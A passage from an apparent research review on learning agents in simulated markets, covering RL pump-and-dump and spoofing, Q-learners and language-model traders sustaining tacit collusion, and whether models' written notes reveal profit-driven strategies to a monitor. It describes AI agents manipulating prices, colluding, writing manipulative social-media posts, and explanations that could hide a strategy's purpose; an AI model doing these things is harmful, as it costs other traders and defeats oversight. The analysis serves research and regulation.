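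These profits depend heavily on δ. At δ = 0.5, the best plan of this shape would earn only about a fiftieth as much, and at δ = 1, the plan would lose money at any size. A δ of 0.1 is near the bottom of the model's range of 0 to 1, so the example favours a manipulator.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learning agent could find such a plan by training one for 500 episodes of 21 steps each, then running the trained agent 1,000 times. The agent consists of two neural networks, one that chooses how much to trade and another that estimates future reward. Its only inputs are its inventory, the time and the price. After training, it bought for 20 periods and sold in the last one. The researchers compared it with methods that use the correct price formula, either with the true parameters or with estimates from simulated trades.

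| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with two trading speeds, true parameters | 0.0032 (p = 0.48) | 0.0014 (p = 0.07) | 0.0013 (p = 0.01) |
| Numerical optimizer, true parameters | 0.0048 (p = 0.58) | 0.0025 (p = 0.11) | 0.0023 (p = 0.02) |
| Numerical optimizer, parameters estimated from 5,000 simulated trades | −0.4082 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| Learning agent | 0.0011 (p = 0.40) | 0.0005 (p = 0.01) | 0.0005 (p = 0.001) |

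The figures are average profits per run, and p is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. At the highest volatility, no method earned a statistically significant profit. This is the realistic setting, since the researchers based it on Microsoft shares in April 2018. The agent succeeded at only two volatilities, both between an eighth and a fifth of that level.

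Higher volatility makes the profit hard to detect but does not reduce its expected value, because σ does not appear in the formula for expected profit. If the agent's true average profit is 0.0005, distinguishing it from zero at the highest volatility would take nearly 30,000 test runs, and the researchers ran 1,000. A firm might therefore run a manipulative policy without enough data to know that it is profitable.

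At the middle volatility, an optimizer that knows the whole market model earned five times as much on average as the learning agent, but only the agent's profit was statistically significant. The optimizer's results varied more than six times as widely, probably because it took larger positions, so the same number of runs gave a less certain estimate of its average profit. The researchers also say that the optimizer with estimated parameters made a significant profit at this volatility when it had 5,000 simulated trades to learn from, but only 5% of its 100 repetitions gave a significant result, which is about what chance alone would produce.

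### Did the reward build in the pump?

The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues print for each step is

r_t = S_t v_t − κv_t²

Buying costs money, but in this formula a purchase adds the price times the quantity to the reward. As the researchers note, the quantity that maximizes the reward at each step is S_t/(2κ), which is positive whenever the price is. With κ = 0.0003, this quantity exceeds the maximum purchase of 15 units at any price above 0.009. The formula would reward buying even if the agent's trades had no effect on the price. The requirement to end with zero holdings then forces a sale in the last period, so the reward formula and this rule together account for the pump's whole pattern of buying and then selling.

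When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term in the reward formula, which brings the formula close to the trader's actual cash flow, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. In their model, selling first is as profitable as buying first. The direction of the agent's trades therefore follows from how they wrote the reward and is not evidence that the agent learned how prices respond.

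The size of the agent's trades is puzzling. Buying 15 units per period would lose about 28 per run on average, but the agent made a small profit. The spread of its test results implies that it bought about 0.05 units per period, if it bought steadily. The cash-flow formula gives an expected profit of about 0.0005 for that plan, which matches the reported average. That trade size is close to the best for this kind of plan, but it isn't obvious from the printed reward why the agent would learn it. The code may have used a different formula, or some other part of the training may have kept the trades small.

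A useful check would be to retrain the agent with θ set to zero, so that its trades had no permanent effect on the price. If it still bought small amounts for 20 periods and then sold, it would not have discovered manipulation. Without that check, the study is good evidence that a profitable round trip exists in this market model and that the trained agent carried one out, but much weaker evidence that the agent found it by learning how its trades affect the price.

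### Other schemes that agents have learned

In other experiments, the manipulation depends on traders who follow price movements. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite one by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm arrived at a pump-and-dump by trading against trend followers. Such an algorithm improves a population of strategies by selection and variation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a similar result with several learning agents, from Goldstein's work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. When the asset's value rose, the agents bought together and drove the price above that value. They then wound down their positions, profiting from momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising.

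The agents that did this used a form of Q-learning with planning, which predicts how the market will develop. Agents that only reacted to past results behaved differently. This suggests that a scheme with many steps may require some planning. But these agents planned in numbers and exchanged no messages, so planning doesn't require written reasoning.

Manipulating one market can also bring profits outside it. A financial benchmark is a reference price, often computed from trades, that other contracts use to determine who owes what. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a trader that also stands to gain from such a benchmark. The manipulator did worse on its trades in the market but gained more from the benchmark. For example, a trader might lose $4 by overpaying for shares and gain $10 on a contract tied to their price, at the expense of whoever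 holds the other side of the contract. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues) cites this line of work as showing that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can find manipulative practices when profit is the only goal.

The other traders in that market were "zero-intelligence" traders, who follow simple random rules. The benchmark manipulation depended on these traders failing to notice and trade against the distorted price. Unlike spoofing, it did not depend on misleading them, since they do not try to read the order book.

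In one experiment, the manipulation consists of text. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) combines a reinforcement-learning trader with a language model that writes social media posts. In a simulated market, the trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating the posts' sentiment. A monitor could read these posts but might not find their purpose in them, because they are written for other traders.

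### Are the simulated markets too easy to exploit?

As in the analytical model, the other traders in these simulations never learn from being misled. Byrd's ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day to all other traders when the unguided agent was present, based on adding up the average results in the table above and the result for the fast trader nearest the exchange. Yet they kept relying on the order book, whereas a real firm would presumably have switched off its program or changed it long before then. The agent itself captured less than 1% of that money. Most of it went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side of the fast traders' mistakes, so the harm from spoofing can be far larger than the spoofer's profit.

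Gu and colleagues tested whether liquidity, the ease of trading large amounts quickly and cheaply, might limit spoofing in practice. Their simulated market has a market maker, 12 zero-intelligence traders and 12 traders who use recent orders and trades to estimate which prices will be accepted. The spoofer always places a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and a genuine offer to sell one unit. In one version, reinforcement learning chooses the selling price. The experiment can show how much the false bid is worth in different markets, but not whether an agent would discover spoofing, because the false bid is built in.

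The researchers varied the market maker's prices to create nine levels of liquidity. Spoofing was much less profitable in the most liquid markets. There, the spoofer's best selling price, found by testing a range of fixed values, was only 10 ticks above the asset's estimated value, compared with 140 ticks in the least liquid market. The market maker's offers to sell near the asset's value counter the false impression of demand, and other traders buy from the market maker first if the spoofer asks for more. A spoofer in a liquid market therefore has to settle for a small profit on each of many sales.

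Spoofers that updated their orders more often also earned more. One that updated about every 50 time steps earned more than one that updated about every 167, by 34.5% in the most liquid market and 12.6% in the least liquid. The slower spoofer also had more of its false bids filled by accident.

Liquidity reduced the gains from spoofing, but all the spoofing strategies still made a profit on average in the most liquid market, at least against traders who never grow suspicious. Because the gains shrank with liquidity, Byrd's profits may overstate what spoofing would earn in a heavily traded stock.

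Goldstein is more confident about simulations. He argues that people may behave differently because they are in a laboratory but a learning algorithm will not, so results from simulated markets should be quite credible. This is a fair point about the algorithm, but whether manipulation is profitable depends on how everyone else in the market responds, which the experimenter decides in a simulation.

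All of these experiments took place in simulated markets, and none provides evidence that a learning agent has discovered manipulation in a live market. Such evidence would be hard to obtain. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so an outsider could not trace even a clear pattern of false bids to a learned policy.

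## How can trading algorithms restrain competition without agreeing to?

Spoofing and pumping work by misleading other traders or moving the price against them. Traders who share an information advantage can also profit by each trading less on what they know. Less of their information then shows up in the price, so they all trade at better prices, at the expense of whoever is on the other side. But each would earn even more by trading aggressively while the others held back, and economists generally think people need to communicate to sustain such an arrangement. In simulations, learning algorithms have sustained it with no means of communicating, and in some of these simulations no trader punishes a rival for trading more aggressively.

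### Why holding back pays

The standard model of trading on private information comes from the economist Albert Kyle in 1985. An asset has a true value v, which differs from its average v̄ by a random amount. Informed traders know v before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell a random amount u for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total order flow y, the sum of everyone's orders, so it can't tell informed orders from noise. It sets the price at

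p = v̄ + λy

where λ is the price impact, the amount by which each unit ordered moves the price.

Suppose there are two informed traders, and that v and u each have a standard deviation of 1. Trader 1 orders β₁(v − v̄) units, where the intensity β₁ measures how hard it trades on the news. Its profit is its order times v − p, which averages

π₁ = β₁[1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)]

The term in brackets is the share of the news that the price has not yet absorbed.

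If trader 1 takes its rival's intensity as given, its best choice is β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). When both traders choose this way, each trades with intensity 1/(3λ). A market maker that sets the price to its best estimate of v then uses λ = √2/3, or about 0.47, so the competitive intensity is 0.71. A cartel would maximise the traders' combined profit by having each trade with intensity 1/(4λ), which is 0.53 if the price impact λ stays the same.

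| | Trader 1's intensity | Trader 2's intensity | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Trader 1 cheats | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit, so trading less raises profit by at most 12.5%. If the market maker noticed the smaller orders and adjusted λ, the gain would be only about 6%. The price also becomes less accurate. On average, it moves two thirds of the way from v̄ to v under competition, but half the way under the cartel.

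The last row shows the gain from defecting. Against a rival at 0.53, a trader's best reply is 0.80. The trader then earns more than it would in the cartel, while the rival that stays at 0.53 earns less than it would under competition.

### What deters cheating

In a single period, nothing deters cheating. If the same traders meet repeatedly, each can threaten to compete from then on if the other cheats. With a discount factor of γ, holding back forever is worth 0.265/(1 − γ). Cheating once and then competing forever is worth 0.298 + 0.236γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good if

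γ ≥ (0.298 − 0.265)/(0.298 − 0.236) ≈ 0.53

The threshold is 9/17. A trader who weights future profits below this will cheat despite the threat. With three traders, the threshold rises to 0.57.

The punishment need not last forever, but one period is too short, because an algorithm gains 0.033 by cheating and loses only 0.029 in a period of competition. Two periods are enough if γ is at least 0.67.

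This arithmetic assumes that cheating is always detected, but a trader in Kyle's market sees the price and not its rival's order. Green and Porter proposed a solution in 1984, now called a price-trigger strategy. Traders hold back as long as the price stays within a set range, and punish suspected cheating by competing for a while if it leaves that range. Noise will sometimes trigger the punishment when nobody has cheated. If there is too much noise, traders can no longer usefully infer from the price what the rival did.

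In Kyle's original market, there is always too much noise for traders to detect cheating reliably. Cheating adds 0.27 units to the total order for each unit of news, while noise orders have a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the noise doesn't make cheating easier to detect, because informed traders use the noise to hide their orders from the market maker and shrink those orders in proportion.

### Two Q-learners in a Kyle market

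*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) changes this market so that prices can reveal more information. It adds investors who ignore news and buy more when the price falls below its average, and a market maker who dislikes holding inventory. When these investors respond strongly to the price, they absorb most of the informed orders, and the price impact, λ, stays close to 1/ξ, where ξ measures the strength of their response. In the main experiments ξ is 500, so λ is about 0.002 and informed traders no longer need noise to conceal their orders.

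The researchers compare low noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and high noise, with a standard deviation of 100. The formulas above show how much this matters when the asset is worth one unit more than average:

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise if both traders hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price rise if one cheats | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Standard deviation of the price due to noise | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
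| Extra profit from cheating | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Standard deviation of the cheat's profit due to noise | 0.04 | 37.5 |

When noise is low, a trader can easily tell from the price whether its rival cheated, but this is hard when noise is high. High noise makes it equally hard for a trader to tell from its own results whether cheating is profitable.

Both informed traders use Q-learning, with a table of values Q(s, x) for each state s and order x. The state consists of last period's price, last period's true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

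new Q(s, x) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, x) + η × [π + γ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit it made, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is the value of the best order in that state. The learning rate η sets how far one result can shift an entry. In the main experiments, η is 0.01 and γ is 0.95. The program usually sends the order with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often as training continues. Training stops when neither trader's preferred orders have changed for a million periods. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

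To measure restraint, they compare the traders' profit π_C with the competitive profit π_N and the cartel profit π_M:

Δ = (π_C − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. With low noise, Δ averaged about 0.75. The researchers estimate that this is about 10% more profit than under competition, which fits the arithmetic above, since three quarters of the cartel's 12.5% gain is 9.4%. Traders can capture three quarters of the gain by reducing their trading intensity only halfway from the competitive level to the cartel's.

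Dou and colleagues list the paper as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, so a published version may differ.

### Learning to punish

When noise was low and ξ was high, nearly all runs ended with price-trigger strategies. An earlier, March 2025 version of the paper explains how two programs with no concept of a rival can learn them. Early in training, when both traders order at random, large orders earn the most, so both programs learn to favour them. As random choices become rarer, they trade aggressively against each other. Large orders now cause large price moves, and the value of the states that follow such moves falls to the competitive level.

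When the last price move was modest, a large order leads to a large price move, and so to one of the low-value states. The table entry for the large order therefore falls until it is below the entry for a small order. Both programs then switch to small orders in this state, which keeps price moves modest and confirms the small order's higher value. After a large price move, a large order is still the best choice because the other program will also send one. The programs thus learn to send small orders after modest price moves and large ones after large moves. Dou and colleagues call this process pure pattern recognition, as opposed to human coordination, in which people understand that punishment follows cheating.

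Several tests support this account. In one, the researchers forced one of the trained trading algorithms to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded more aggressively than usual, and both earned less than usual. The algorithm that had deviated took part in its own punishment because it was following the same price rule as its rival. Tran and Yu have since re-examined Q-learners with a paired version of this test.

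The traders also punished price moves that neither had caused. The researchers added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against both traders. Noise orders equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a typical informed order all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker response in the one after. An order of 0.25% produced no response on average. The researchers take this as a sign of a trigger, but the evidence is weakened because an order that small would usually not have changed the price the traders received. That price is rounded to one of 31 levels, and the order moves it by at most about a tenth of the gap between levels before rounding.

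The most convincing test removed last period's price from the state. Without it, the programs could no longer learn to punish, and Δ fell to zero even though noise was still low. Patience also mattered, as the theory of enforcement predicts. Raising γ from 0.05 to 0.95 increased Δ when noise was low but made little difference when noise was high.

The punishment for cheating is fairly mild, but enough to make cheating unprofitable. To reproduce the average response, the researchers' theoretical traders return to competition with a probability of about one third, for up to two periods. If both traders are halfway between competition and the cartel, the best one-period cheat gains about 3.2% of a period's profit. The expected punishment costs roughly 3.5% to 5%, depending on how likely the second period is, so cheating loses a little money. This agrees with the researchers' tests, which suggest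 that neither trader could gain from a small change to its strategy. They acknowledge that the strategies don't meet the stricter theoretical standard, which requires every trader to act in its own interest after any possible history, including one that never occurs in practice.

### Learning to avoid large orders

With high noise, Δ was also well above zero, but the traders reached this outcome differently. When the researchers forced one trader to order more, its rival lost money but did not retaliate. The first trader still returned to its usual order in the next period.

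Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning bias. The program abandons large orders after bad luck and then tries them too rarely to correct its estimate of their value. Suppose a small order always earns 10, while a large order earns either 34 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 12. Suppose also, for simplicity, that γ is 0, η is 0.1, and the program starts with the correct values. One bad result lowers its estimate for the large order to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−10) = 9.8. This is less than 10, so the program switches to the small order, and the estimate for the large order stays at 9.8 unless the program tries it again at random.

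A good result raises the value to 14.2 instead. The program keeps sending large orders, so later results can correct this overestimate. Even then, two bad results in a row would lower the value to 9.6, and the program would stop sending large orders. The program therefore corrects only its overestimates and behaves as if it disliked risk, though its reward contains no penalty for risk.

In the Kyle market, this bias favours small orders because noise affects profit in proportion to order size. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, the price rises and the program overpays on every unit. Larger orders lose more in this way, so the program is more likely to abandon them. When both programs mistakenly abandon larger orders, each benefits because the other trades less.

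Which route the traders take depends on the market:

| Investors who ignore news | Noise | How the traders come to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong presence (ξ = 500) | Low | Price-trigger strategies |
| Strong presence (ξ = 500) | High | Over-pruning bias |
| Weak presence (ξ = 5) | Low or high | Over-pruning bias |

When these investors had a strong presence, price triggers were most common at noise levels up to about 3 units, over-pruning was most common above about 20, and both occurred in between. As noise increased, Δ first fell, because the price became a poorer guide to what the rival had done, and then rose as the bias grew stronger. When these investors have a weak presence, the market is close to Kyle's original one, where informed traders place smaller orders when there is less noise, so the price is never a good guide to what the rival has done.

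Neither route requires communication or a plan. A program's table has no entry for a rival, a threat or a promise. In the first route, however, the table's high values for large orders after large price moves work as a threat, and an analyst could recover it from the table, as with a learned spoof. In the second, each trader holds back because it underestimates what a larger order would earn, and the table contains nothing that works as a threat.

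So only the first outcome is enforced, and this affects how stable it is. In the March version, Dou and colleagues gave the two traders different learning rates in the high-noise market. A lower learning rate averages over more results and so reduces the bias. The table shows one trader's Δ:

| | Rival's learning rate is 0.1 | Rival's learning rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Own learning rate is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
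| Own learning rate is 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Whatever the rival does, the trader earns more with the lower learning rate, but if both switch to it, most of the extra profit disappears. This is the same temptation as in the cartel table, except that here the trader cheats by learning better. A competitor with a more careful program could therefore break up the arrangement. Dou and colleagues argue that this might not happen, because when they let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs tended to settle on high ones, which kept both traders' profits up. This surprising result does not show that either program would punish the other for switching.

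### How realistic is the training?

Depending on the setting, training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period a second during US stock market hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion over 8,000 years. In discussion slides that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asks whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, and whether there would be enough data in a market whose conditions keep changing. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

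This deals with the cost of training but raises another problem. In the experiments, the two traders learned together, adapting to each other over millions of periods. Real competitors would train separately, each against its own guess at what the other does. A program that learned in its simulator to punish large price moves might then meet a rival that had not learned to do so. Over-pruning seems less vulnerable, since it depends mainly on noise and the learning rate. Yang points to other studies in which Q-learners favoured safe actions, including one by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market makers failed to undercut each other's prices.

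Yang also doubts that programs that behave as economic theory predicts have learned its principles. Whether they have makes no difference to the other investors in the market. The two traders earned about 54 each per period with both low and high noise. The investors who ignore news lost about 108 with low noise and 88 with high noise, when the noise traders lost another 20. Most of the traders' profit comes from knowing the asset's value in advance rather than from restraining their trading, since by the formulas above they would have earned about 49 each under full competition.

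### Should this be called collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, but the Wharton paper's abstract says that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

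Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and explicitly set aside intent. To count as collusion, the traders must earn more than they would in competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. The researchers say competition law focuses on communication or shared intent and so largely misses conduct of this kind, even when it does similar harm.

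Brown is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion," but economists also speak of tacit collusion, so the absence of an agreement doesn't rule it out. His objection also doesn't change the experimental result that, with low noise, the traders' extra profit depended on their ability to respond to past prices. Whether there can be wrongdoing without intent is a separate question that cannot be answered by simulation.

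A more damaging criticism is that the definition is too broad. Two traders who both overestimated the price impact of their orders would trade too little and earn more than competitive profits. Either could gain at the other's expense by trading more. They would meet both of the definition's conditions without responding to each other, and over-pruning is a similar mistake.

Economists also disagree about what counts as algorithmic collusion in product markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning programs that set prices for competing sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished price cuts for a limited period, then gradually returned to high prices. Other studies have found high profits without punishment, which critics regard as spurious collusion,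 a failure to learn how to compete. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. They argue that it deserves equal attention because it is just as robust and has largely the same effects, making prices less informative and the market less liquid.

That is a good reason for a regulator to care about both, but they should have different names because their remedies differ. A firm that discovers over-pruning in its own program has a reason to fix it, since the corrected program would earn more at its rival's expense. If the program has instead learned to punish, the firm has no such reason, because trading harder would provoke a response from the rival that costs the firm money.

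## What do language-model traders learn from reinforcement learning, and does their writing match it?

Unlike a Q-learner, which stores only a table of numbers, a language model can write down its plan. But the mathematics of the training gives little reason to expect that training a model for profit will also lead it to write down the plan that earns the profit. In experiments by Tran and Yu, small language models learned to match a rival's price cuts, which sometimes made cutting unprofitable, without writing any reasoning.

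### Why a profit reward leaves the text free

Tran and Yu train their models with the group-based method described earlier, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the simplified form they use, each update moves the model's weights in the direction

average over answers of [(G − Ḡ)/s] × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

G is the discounted return from that answer onwards, Ḡ is the mean of G in the same period across the group of eight sessions, and s is a standard deviation that only sets the scale. π(answer | prompt) is the probability the model gives the answer, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes the answer more likely. The term in square brackets is the advantage, which is positive when G is above the group's average.

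A language model writes its answer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model writes a sentence and then an order, the sentence also gets credit for the order's profit, even if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model writes one of three sentences before each bid, each equally often: "demand looks strong", "mislead the buyers first" or "keep it small". A large bid earns 10 and a small one earns nothing. If the model bids large 90% of the time after either of the first two sentences and 10% of the time after the third, the average profits are 9, 9 and 1. The overall mean is 6.33, so the first two sentences each have an average advantage of +2.67 before scaling. Training makes both more likely, and admitting the intent to mislead earns no extra reward. If the model bid large equally often after all three sentences, each sentence's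 average advantage would be zero. Training would then favour large bids without favouring any of the three sentences.

A profit reward can still change what the model writes. In a small batch, some sentences will appear alongside profitable orders by chance and be reinforced. The same weights produce both sentences and orders, so an update to one can alter the other. If the model rereads a note in the next period, the note can affect later orders and be reinforced for that effect. A model that already tends to explain itself may also keep doing so. The argument shows only that a profit reward does not favour an accurate explanation over an inaccurate one that leads to the same trades.

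Tran and Yu's trained models cannot be used to test this argument, because they had reasoning switched off, wrote no notes and replied only with an order or a price. Their results show what a language model can learn from profit without writing notes or reasoning. The notes and reasoning that Tran and Yu analyse come from other models, which they prompted but did not train.

### A price cut that never happened

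Besides the Kyle market, Tran and Yu use the pricing game in which Calvano and colleagues found collusion. Two firms each pay 1 to make a unit and set their prices at the same time. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25)]

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit, the monopoly price, is 1.925. The formula gives these profits, in multiples of the competitive profit:

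| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Both charge 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.80, firm 2 charges 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.06 |

Tran and Yu's deviation test checks whether firm 2 would punish such a cut. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes and all future random draws. In the copy, they replace one agent's action for a single period, then let both versions continue. For example, both firms might charge 1.81 in the original while the altered firm charges 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1.00.

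Even a firm that cares only about its current profit, and so isn't trying to punish its rival, will lower its price when the rival does, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore call a response enforcement only if it is larger than this and the original cut is not profitable.

The researchers checked the test in several ways. When they copied a market without changing anything, open-weight models gave the same answers in 94% to 98% of calls. Models accessed through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23% to 45% of calls, which added noise but no measurable bias. The researchers also retrained agents with the discount factor γ set to 0, since an agent that gives no weight to future rewards has no reason to punish. Finally, they multiplied all costs and customers' valuations by ten. This leaves the strategic problem unchanged, so a strategy should scale with the numbers,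 but a habit tied to particular numbers will not.

Finally, they tested agents known to punish. When Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, was told to punish, its response to a cut was 1.72. Trading agents with similar instructions showed a clear response of 0.34 in trading intensity when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total order flow, the response was 0.06 and not statistically significant, because noise kept setting off the punishment in both copies. The test could therefore miss real enforcement in an anonymous market.

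When a rival cut its price in the pricing game, Q-learners responded with a cut 1.30 times as large, and the rival's cut lost money. They also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were responding to any departure from the usual pattern. In the Kyle market with ordinary noise, Q-learners moved 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome, but the rival did not respond to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute this restraint to over-pruning, and it disappeared when they also updated the values of orders the program had not sent.

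Tran and Yu's result for the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues is weaker than the original. The rival responded to cheating by changing its trading intensity by 0.41, which is tiny if the competitive intensity there is about 167, as the formulas for that market imply. Cheating still gained about 1% of a period's profit. Tran and Yu used a learning rate of 0.15, against 0.01 in the original experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

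### What the language models learned from profit

In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the models learned fixed rules. In the Kyle market, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, learned to order exactly the asset's value. With a noise level of 2, this made it look slightly more restrained than a cartel, and it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. In a separate run with a noise level of 1, it learned the same rule but looked far more aggressive than a competitive trader. The model traded the same way when it had no rival, so it only looked like a cartel because of the market's scale.

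In the pricing game, self-play led the same model to charge its cost plus 0.50 in all but 2 of 8,000 prices, slightly above the competitive price. It did not respond when its rival cut prices. When Tran and Yu multiplied the game's currency values by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

Training against scripted rivals produced higher prices. One rival, the copier, repeats whatever price the model charged in the previous period, so a price cut wins customers only once. The other, the cheater, charges the monopoly price, but from the third period on it cuts that price by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and ran the deviation test.

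| Model trained against | Usual price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| The copier | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| The cheater (first run) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

(The last column covers nine periods, in multiples of one period's competitive profit. The self-play pair loses from a cut because it starts near the competitive price.)

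The copier-trained and cheater-trained pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, but they would react very differently to a competitor. The copier-trained model learned to avoid cutting its own price. It never encountered a rival that cut first, so it didn't learn how to respond, and any competitor could profit by undercutting it. This happened in all three runs. The cheater-trained model learned to copy its rival's last price, so whoever cuts its price ends up worse off.

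Copying the cheater's price cuts was profitable in training because the cheater returned to the monopoly price after each cut. The model matched each cut one period late, so it undercut a rival that had already raised its price. The rule's function was to take customers from a cheater, and it enforced a high price only when the model played against a copy of itself. If the model had truthfully explained the rule's purpose, it might have described undercutting, and a monitor looking for plans to support a cartel would have found none.

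### How firm is the enforcement?

The cheater-trained result varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. In seven of nine runs, the pair held high prices and the rival fully matched a 10% price cut. The cut lost money in four of these seven, by 0.18, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.06 of a period's competitive profit, and gained between 0.08 and 0.35 in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the 95% interval for the true share that enforce high prices, by making a cut unprofitable, is 14% to 79%.

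The setup makes a 10% cut close to break-even. From a price of 2.00, the cut gains 0.395 in the first period and loses 0.434 in the next, when the rival copies it. If both firms keep copying each other, the cut passes back and forth, and gains and losses alternate. At a discount factor of 0.95, the total is +0.20 over nine periods but −0.18 over an infinite horizon, and one extra period would turn the nine-period gain into a small loss. The count of four therefore depends partly on where the researchers stopped measuring. The results are clearer for larger cuts, since a 20% cut always lost money in the runs that held high prices. In the first run, a cut of up to 5% was profitable even though the rival matched it.

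The result also depended on the training method and the model. With PPO, a common alternative to GRPO, all three runs enforced, one narrowly. Among larger Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, three of nine pairs enforced.

### The price war that nobody tried

A model would have earned about 5% more over an episode by responding to the cheating rival with price wars than by matching it, even though each war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit. A price war meant setting a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's cheating price, which stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods. None of the language models learned to use price wars without help.

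The GRPO formula explains why, because it can only strengthen answers that the model gives. It also changes nothing when all eight sessions in a group earn the same return, since G then equals Ḡ. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Larger models did not start wars more often before training. Four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters started 2 wars in 31,543 answers.

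Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and credited the model as though it had chosen the war itself. By the end of all four runs, price wars made up 30% to 58% of the model's own answers. The model did not learn to use them when the forced wars still took place but were left out of the update. Even after learning price wars, only one of the four pairs used one in response to a 10% cut from the price where they had settled.

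Q-learners, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience as GRPO used. With about the same amount as GRPO, they found it in one run of 50. A language model that reasoned about its rival's behaviour before answering might try a price war deliberately, so written reasoning could affect which strategies training can find. Tran and Yu did not train any model with reasoning switched on.

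Text in the prompt can change what these models do. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt, 16 of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B models opened at exactly that price in at least 97% of sessions, and 12 kept charging it almost throughout. A model might also follow a price it wrote in its own notes, and the note would then help cause the behaviour.

### What prompted agents wrote about price wars

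Tran and Yu compared what prompted pricing agents wrote with how they behaved. They searched the agents' responses, including any notes and reasoning, for "price war" and words beginning with "retaliat", and ran the deviation test on the same kinds of agent.

| Agent | Responses that mention price wars or retaliation | Response to a 10% cut | Response expected without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
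| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told to maximise only current profit | 2% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

(gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models from OpenAI.)

GPT-5.2's conduct matched its writing. In one plan it wrote "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and it did match cuts. A monitor could have predicted this behaviour from the rule. But the rule did not guarantee a cartel, since only two of the eight sessions reached cartel-like prices and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

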